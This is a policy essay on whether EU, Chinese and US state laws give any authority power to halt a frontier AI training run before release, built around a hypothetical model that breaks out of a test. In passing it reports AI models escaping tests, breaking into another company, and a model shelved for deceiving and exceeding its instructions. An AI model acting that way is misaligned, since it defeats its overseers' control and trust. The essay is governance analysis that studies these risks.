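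Emergency powers go further, because after an "especially grave" incident the State Council or the national legislature can decide on a state of emergency, and the authorities may then restrict organisations' rights and increase their duties. These powers would almost certainly cover closing a data centre. The law also requires the authorities to match the measures to the danger, choose the option that best protects people's rights and interests, and lift the restrictions once the danger has passed. A bad test result would be a very weak reason to declare an emergency. The government would have a good reason if M had already shut down a city's power supply, but the harm would have been done by then.

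### Framework 2.0 and the general AI law

Chinese officials have considered that people might lose control of AI. On 15 September 2025 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The CAC guided the project, and the country's computer emergency response centre and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework's proposals for keeping humans in charge of final decisions, including "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

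The framework is not binding, but it could become the source of binding rules, because Chinese standards bodies have moved quickly before. Four months after the first version came out, TC260 published a plan for standards based on it, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force before the end of 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The Cybersecurity Law requires network products and services to meet mandatory national standards, so a mandatory standard on circuit breakers could bind developers without a new law. Such a standard would make M easier to switch off, but somebody would still need the authority to order M's developer to do so.

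A general AI law could supply that authority. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, and a group of scholars produced their own proposal, which lawyers and researchers discussed in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). The best-known idea in the Chinese academic drafts is a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a government permit. If the list covered research and development, it would come very close to a power to halt development. M's developer would need a permit before 1 January, and the regulator could refuse it, attach conditions or, if the law allowed, withdraw it after the February test. The ethics rules already require approval before listed work begins, but they leave decisions during the work mainly to the company.

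The scholars' drafts have no legal force, and national legislation has moved slowly. Changhao, in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, found no meaningful news of an AI law in the 2025 reports of the legislature's committees. China Daily reported that in March 2026 the legislature's Standing Committee planned only further research on the subject. The State Council's 2026 agenda was more ambitious and included faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*.

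In July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported that China still intended to speed up legislation. On 6 November the Standing Committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and ratified an agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization (People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). China still appears to have no general AI law, and nothing suggests that it will soon require a permit for training.

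### Informal pressure

The rest of the case depends on political practice, not legal texts. Chinese authorities have stopped large technology businesses quickly, sometimes with little legal explanation. In November 2020, financial regulators summoned Jack Ma and other leaders of the payments company Ant Group. The next day, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share listing, which would have been the largest in the world, two days before trading was due to begin.

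The action against Didi, a ride-hailing company, relied more directly on statutes. In July 2021, two days after Didi's shares began trading in New York, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review under the National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law, and barred the company from registering new users during the review. App stores soon had to remove the app. New registrations resumed only in January 2023. The authorities used broadly worded security laws to restrict a business for a year and a half, although existing customers could still order cars.

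The campaign against cryptocurrency mining is a better guide to what could happen to a data centre. In June 2021 Sichuan province told power companies to cut off mining sites within days. Like M, miners run warehouses full of specialised chips. A similar order would shut down M's 100,000 chips, whatever legal arguments M had.

The state also has power over developers through the supply of chips, which is already tight because of American restrictions. In July 2025 the CAC summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. If the government designated M's data centre as critical information infrastructure, the operator would need a security review before buying chips that might affect national security. If it used chips that had not passed the review, the authorities would have to order it to stop using them. That would halt M, but the order would be about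 the chips, and a training cluster is not an obvious example of critical infrastructure in the way that power grids and telephone networks are.

A developer also has many reasons to comply without a formal order. It will need the CAC's cooperation to release M, and it probably depends on local governments for land, electricity and perhaps funding. Suppose a senior official calls the company's founder on 3 February and asks for a pause. The founder could refuse on the grounds that no law requires one, but the company could lose its business as a result. China's leaders could therefore very likely stop M within days if they wanted to. This is a good inference from how the state has treated other companies.

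### Power without a procedure

However, this power can halt training only if somebody decides to use it, and little in the system prompts that decision. Officials would first have to know about the February test, and China doesn't generally require companies to report a training run or an alarming result to the government. The ethics rules are a partial exception. They require a company to register listed research on a national platform within 30 days of its approval and to report on it by 31 March each year. M's developer would have to register M by the end of January and send its next yearly report by the day training ended. But the registration describes the project and its review, so the test result might never appear there unless the company updated the entry. P's developer might decide that the list doesn't cover its model.

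If the news did reach the government, it is unclear which body would have to act. The industry ministry leads on AI ethics, the CAC coordinates network security, the police deal with break-ins and the State Council decides on regional emergencies. Each could reasonably regard an unreleased model that has harmed nobody as another body's responsibility. None of the Chinese laws requires any of them to step in when a model reaches a set level of computation or a dangerous ability. The EU's AI Act at least sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, so the developer and the AI Office know when to start paying attention.

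The precedents also concern activities that the authorities had already decided to restrain. Chinese leaders wanted less risky lending, tighter control of data and no cryptocurrency mining, but they want more AI. The amended Cybersecurity Law includes a promise to support the computing power that training requires, and Sheehan and Singer conclude that Beijing currently gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". An official who stopped M would be delaying a national priority because of a test that few people in government could assess. Sheehan and Singer also write that China's system for evaluating the most serious AI risks lags behind the American one. A cautious official might wait for a second test, and M could finish training in the meantime, since it needs only 58 more days after 1 February.

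There appears to be no publicly known case of Chinese authorities stopping a training run because the model was dangerous. This is weaker evidence that no such halt has happened than it would be in Europe, where the Commission has to give reasons and a company can go to court. If a Chinese developer paused after a telephone call from an official, neither would have a reason to announce it. But a secret halt would affect only that company, because other developers would not learn which test result had led to it and so could not know when they ought to stop.

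## Whether control at release is enough

Neither the EU nor China has a dependable procedure for halting Model M in February. How much that matters depends on what an authority can achieve by controlling release. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen repeatedly said at the Dublin summit in October 2026 that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Meanwhile, scientific advisers were calling for stronger oversight of models developed for internal use. Virkkunen was defending the whole Act, but its firmest powers over models concern the market, so her confidence rests largely on those powers.

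### The case for controlling the market

At €2 per chip-hour, M's training costs €432 million, and the developer can recover this only by selling M or something built with it. An authority that can keep M off the market therefore has some influence in February, even if it has no power over training. If the developer expects questions in October about a break-out on 1 February, it has a good reason to fix the problem early.

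Most people also become exposed to a model when it is released. Before October, M's users are employees whom the company can identify and supervise. Afterwards they include fraudsters and criminal hackers. Regulators can also judge a finished model more accurately than a half-trained one that the developer may throw away.

Some developers accept control at release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports giving the government power to "block unsafe deployments" through a transparent and fair statutory process. That power would cover the release of models but not their training.

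The threat of exclusion works better when the company has more to lose. Suppose M's developer expects to earn €2 billion from M, including €400 million in the EU, and thinks that training on after the February test adds a 30% chance of exclusion from the EU market. The expected loss is €120 million, less than the €144 million that a 30-day pause would cost, so the developer keeps training. If it risked losing every market, the expected loss would be €600 million and it would pause. The threat is therefore much stronger when the developer could lose several large markets at once. It has no direct effect on Model P, which the developer never means to sell, although the company may worry about its other products.

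### The model that OpenAI decided not to sell

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's researchers found the problems in internal tests. They had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

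This is good evidence that a planned release can restrain a developer. OpenAI gave up a launch without any authority ordering it to. It's harder to say how much regulation influenced that decision, since a company might also shelve a deceptive model to protect its customers or its reputation.

But cancelling a launch doesn't delete a model or stop staff from using it. GPT-6.1 Astra ran inside OpenAI at least for testing, and it is not publicly clear whether employees also used it for ordinary work or still can. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that a model must pass a test of its behaviour before staff may work with it. GPT-6.1 might well have failed such a test too, but OpenAI sets the test and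 decides what counts as passing.

The status of GPT-6.1, which OpenAI shelved, depends under EU law on how OpenAI made it. The Commission treats successive versions of a model as one model. If GPT-6.1 came from the same pre-training run as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI supplied GPT-6 Astra in the Union, the duties on systemic risk would also cover GPT-6.1. If it came from a new run, it would be a separate model that never reached the market, and the AI Office would have the least power over a model that OpenAI considered too deceptive to sell.

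### How long models exist before release

The best-known example of a gap between internal use and release is GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in 2023. The public record gives only a minimum for GPT-6 Astra, which is 27 days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that by 7 August 2026 OpenAI had run internal evaluations and said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model launched on 3 September, at first for a limited set of organisations.

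One of these figures measures internal availability and the other runs from a news report about tests, so they don't show that the interval is shrinking. Astra had also existed in some form for longer, since OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI released neither GPT-6.1 Astra nor the prototype from that break-in, so they have no interval to measure.

A shorter interval would strengthen the case for relying on market access, because regulators would get their powers over a model sooner. The case also depends on how much a model can do during the interval. A thousand copies of M working around the clock for 27 days would do about 74 years of work. OpenAI said that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company, so its models already help to make their successors.

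### Harm that comes before release

Theft is the simplest case. If a thief copies M in April, the AI Office can later order the developer to withdraw M from the market, but the thief will keep the copy, which may lack the public version's safeguards. Escapes from tests don't depend on a release either, as the summer's break-outs showed.

Internal use for AI research is a less visible problem. By October, M may have spent 183 days writing code and designing experiments for Model N. If an authority then takes M off the market, the developer still has N, including any unnoticed flaw that M introduced. Pistillo cites researchers who fear that AI systems designing their own successors could set off an explosion in capabilities that people could no longer understand or control. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has called the decision to let AI systems train themselves "the ultimate risk".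 Even if no such explosion happens, a release-based law lets an authority examine M only after M has done much of its work.

A defender of market control could answer that developers also stop voluntarily. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks, as Seetharaman reported on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI restarted one of those runs on 28 August.

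So a frontier developer can pause training for weeks and still launch its next model soon afterwards, which weakens the claim that any halt would be ruinous. However, OpenAI paused only after its models had broken into another company, and it decided for itself when it was safe enough to resume. A halt order would matter most for a developer that would not pause voluntarily or that wanted to resume too early.

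Control at release therefore seems adequate for harms that occur only when customers use a model, at least if the developer plans to sell soon and wants access to the regulated market. It is a poor safeguard against theft, escapes and automated research, and it hardly affects a company that uses its best model only internally.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States has shown that a government can quickly take a model out of use. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The AI Office, by contrast, needed at least 41 days to get answers to two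 rounds of questions.

The letter followed reports that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that the technique had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It objected to the recall of a product deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls at the end of the month, less than three weeks after imposing them.

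The order went further than an EU withdrawal would, because it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, even those working in the United States, from using the models internally. A second letter on 26 June exempted these employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. But the requirement did not apply to Anthropic's American staff, who could apparently keep using both models and training their successors.

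Suppose M's developer were a Californian company with 1,000 researchers, 400 of them foreign nationals. A similar letter in February would take those 400 off the project, and the other 600 could finish the training. Mayer Brown notes that, on a broad reading, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could also need licences. Losing them might slow a training run badly, or even stop it if nobody else could run the cluster. None of this depends on the model being on the market, so export law may give the US government more influence over an unreleased model than the AI Act clearly gives the EU. It is an odd tool for the purpose, though, because a model can break out of a test regardless of its engineers' nationality.

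The order's legal basis is also doubtful. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export-control bureau did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeds the government's powers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented and notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. The head of the bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The department could act within a day partly because it had few procedures to follow. A European authority would have to give reasons and hear the company, which takes longer but makes a mistaken order much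 easier to challenge.

### Three state laws that cover development

Three American states have laws that apply before release. The clearest is California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines a frontier developer as someone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. If M's developer were in California, the law would cover it from 1 January because of the computation it intended to use, although M would not pass 10^26 operations until late on 29 January. European lawyers are still arguing about whether planned computation counts before a model reaches the threshold.

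The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how the company reviews risks before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles a model that gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office could therefore learn about M's internal use in early July, three months before release. A well-funded startup with no revenue would be exempt from these duties even if it trained an identical model.

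The February test probably wouldn't be reported to the office as an incident. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. Even another break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

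If the developer has promised in its framework to pause whenever a model can break out, continuing to train M after 1 February breaks the law. The state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million, which is less than the cost of five hours of M's training. If the developer has made no such promise, it may continue training. The law does not let any authority order the developer to stop.

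New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers that develop, deploy or operate a model above the same threshold in New York, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. As in California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training such a model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's office puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office could ask for more detailed disclosures,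 but it would probably need clearer authority from the legislature to halt a training run.

Illinois followed in July 2026 and added a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits, which do not begin until 2028, matter because the other two states depend heavily on what companies choose to write down. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) reports that large developers must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use.

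Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the Illinois bill, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence to train, because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the agency has no stated ground for refusing it if a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which would come to $90,000 for the whole of M's training, less than the cost of half an hour of computing.

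| Law | What brings a developer under it | Main duties before release | Maximum penalty | Power to order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Starting to train a model intended to exceed 10^26 operations | Follow its own framework, including for internal use; send regular risk summaries (large developers) | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating such a model in the state | Disclosures close to California's; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Apparently none |
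| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Starting to train such a model | Framework, risk summaries for internal use and a yearly outside audit (large developers); incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the engrossed text |

These state laws may not survive in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws, and that the administration's policy framework calls for overriding state rules on "AI development" in particular.

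### What the EU and China would need to borrow

The EU could take its wording on coverage almost directly from California. Lawmakers could extend the definition of a provider to anyone who has begun training a general-purpose model and intends to pass the threshold for systemic risk. They would also have to remove such models from the exclusion in Article 3(63) and from the pre-market exemption in Article 2(8). To cover internal use, they could add "or using it extensively internally" after "placing on the market". The word "extensively" would exempt small trials, though companies would argue about whether use by 50 engineers counts as extensive.

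With these changes, M's developer would clearly have duties in February, but the AI Office would still have no clear power to halt the run. None of the three states offers wording for such a power, so the EU would have to write its own, most naturally by adding a measure to Article 93 that lets the Commission suspend training or internal use. The measure would need to state the level of danger required before it could be used, set a time limit and provide quick access to a court.

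The exclusion in Article 2 of China's Interim Measures would need an exception for models above some threshold, and China would also need an order that covers training and internal use as well as services. Its Data Security Law already has suitable wording, "suspend relevant operations", but applies it to failures to protect data. A general AI law could apply the same wording to dangerous capabilities.

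A rule with such a high threshold would hardly affect most researchers. A university with 500 of M's chips would need almost 16 years to reach 10^26 operations, and about 19 months to reach the EU's 10^25. The rule would burden a few large developers and the people who study their models.

A halt power could also discourage testing. If a bad result on 1 February can stop a €432 million project, the developer has a reason not to run the test, or to design one that M will pass. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making certain tests compulsory and having outsiders run them. California and Illinois already make outside testing easier, because their definitions of "deploy" exclude giving a model to a third party mainly to evaluate it. The EU should copy that exclusion, so that a developer could give M to a university for safety tests without wondering whether it had placed M on the market.

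Safety research also needs access to dangerous models. If an order stopped every internal use of M, the engineers could not find out why it had broken out of the test. A carefully drafted power would let them keep running M on isolated machines but stop the training run and all other work with the model.
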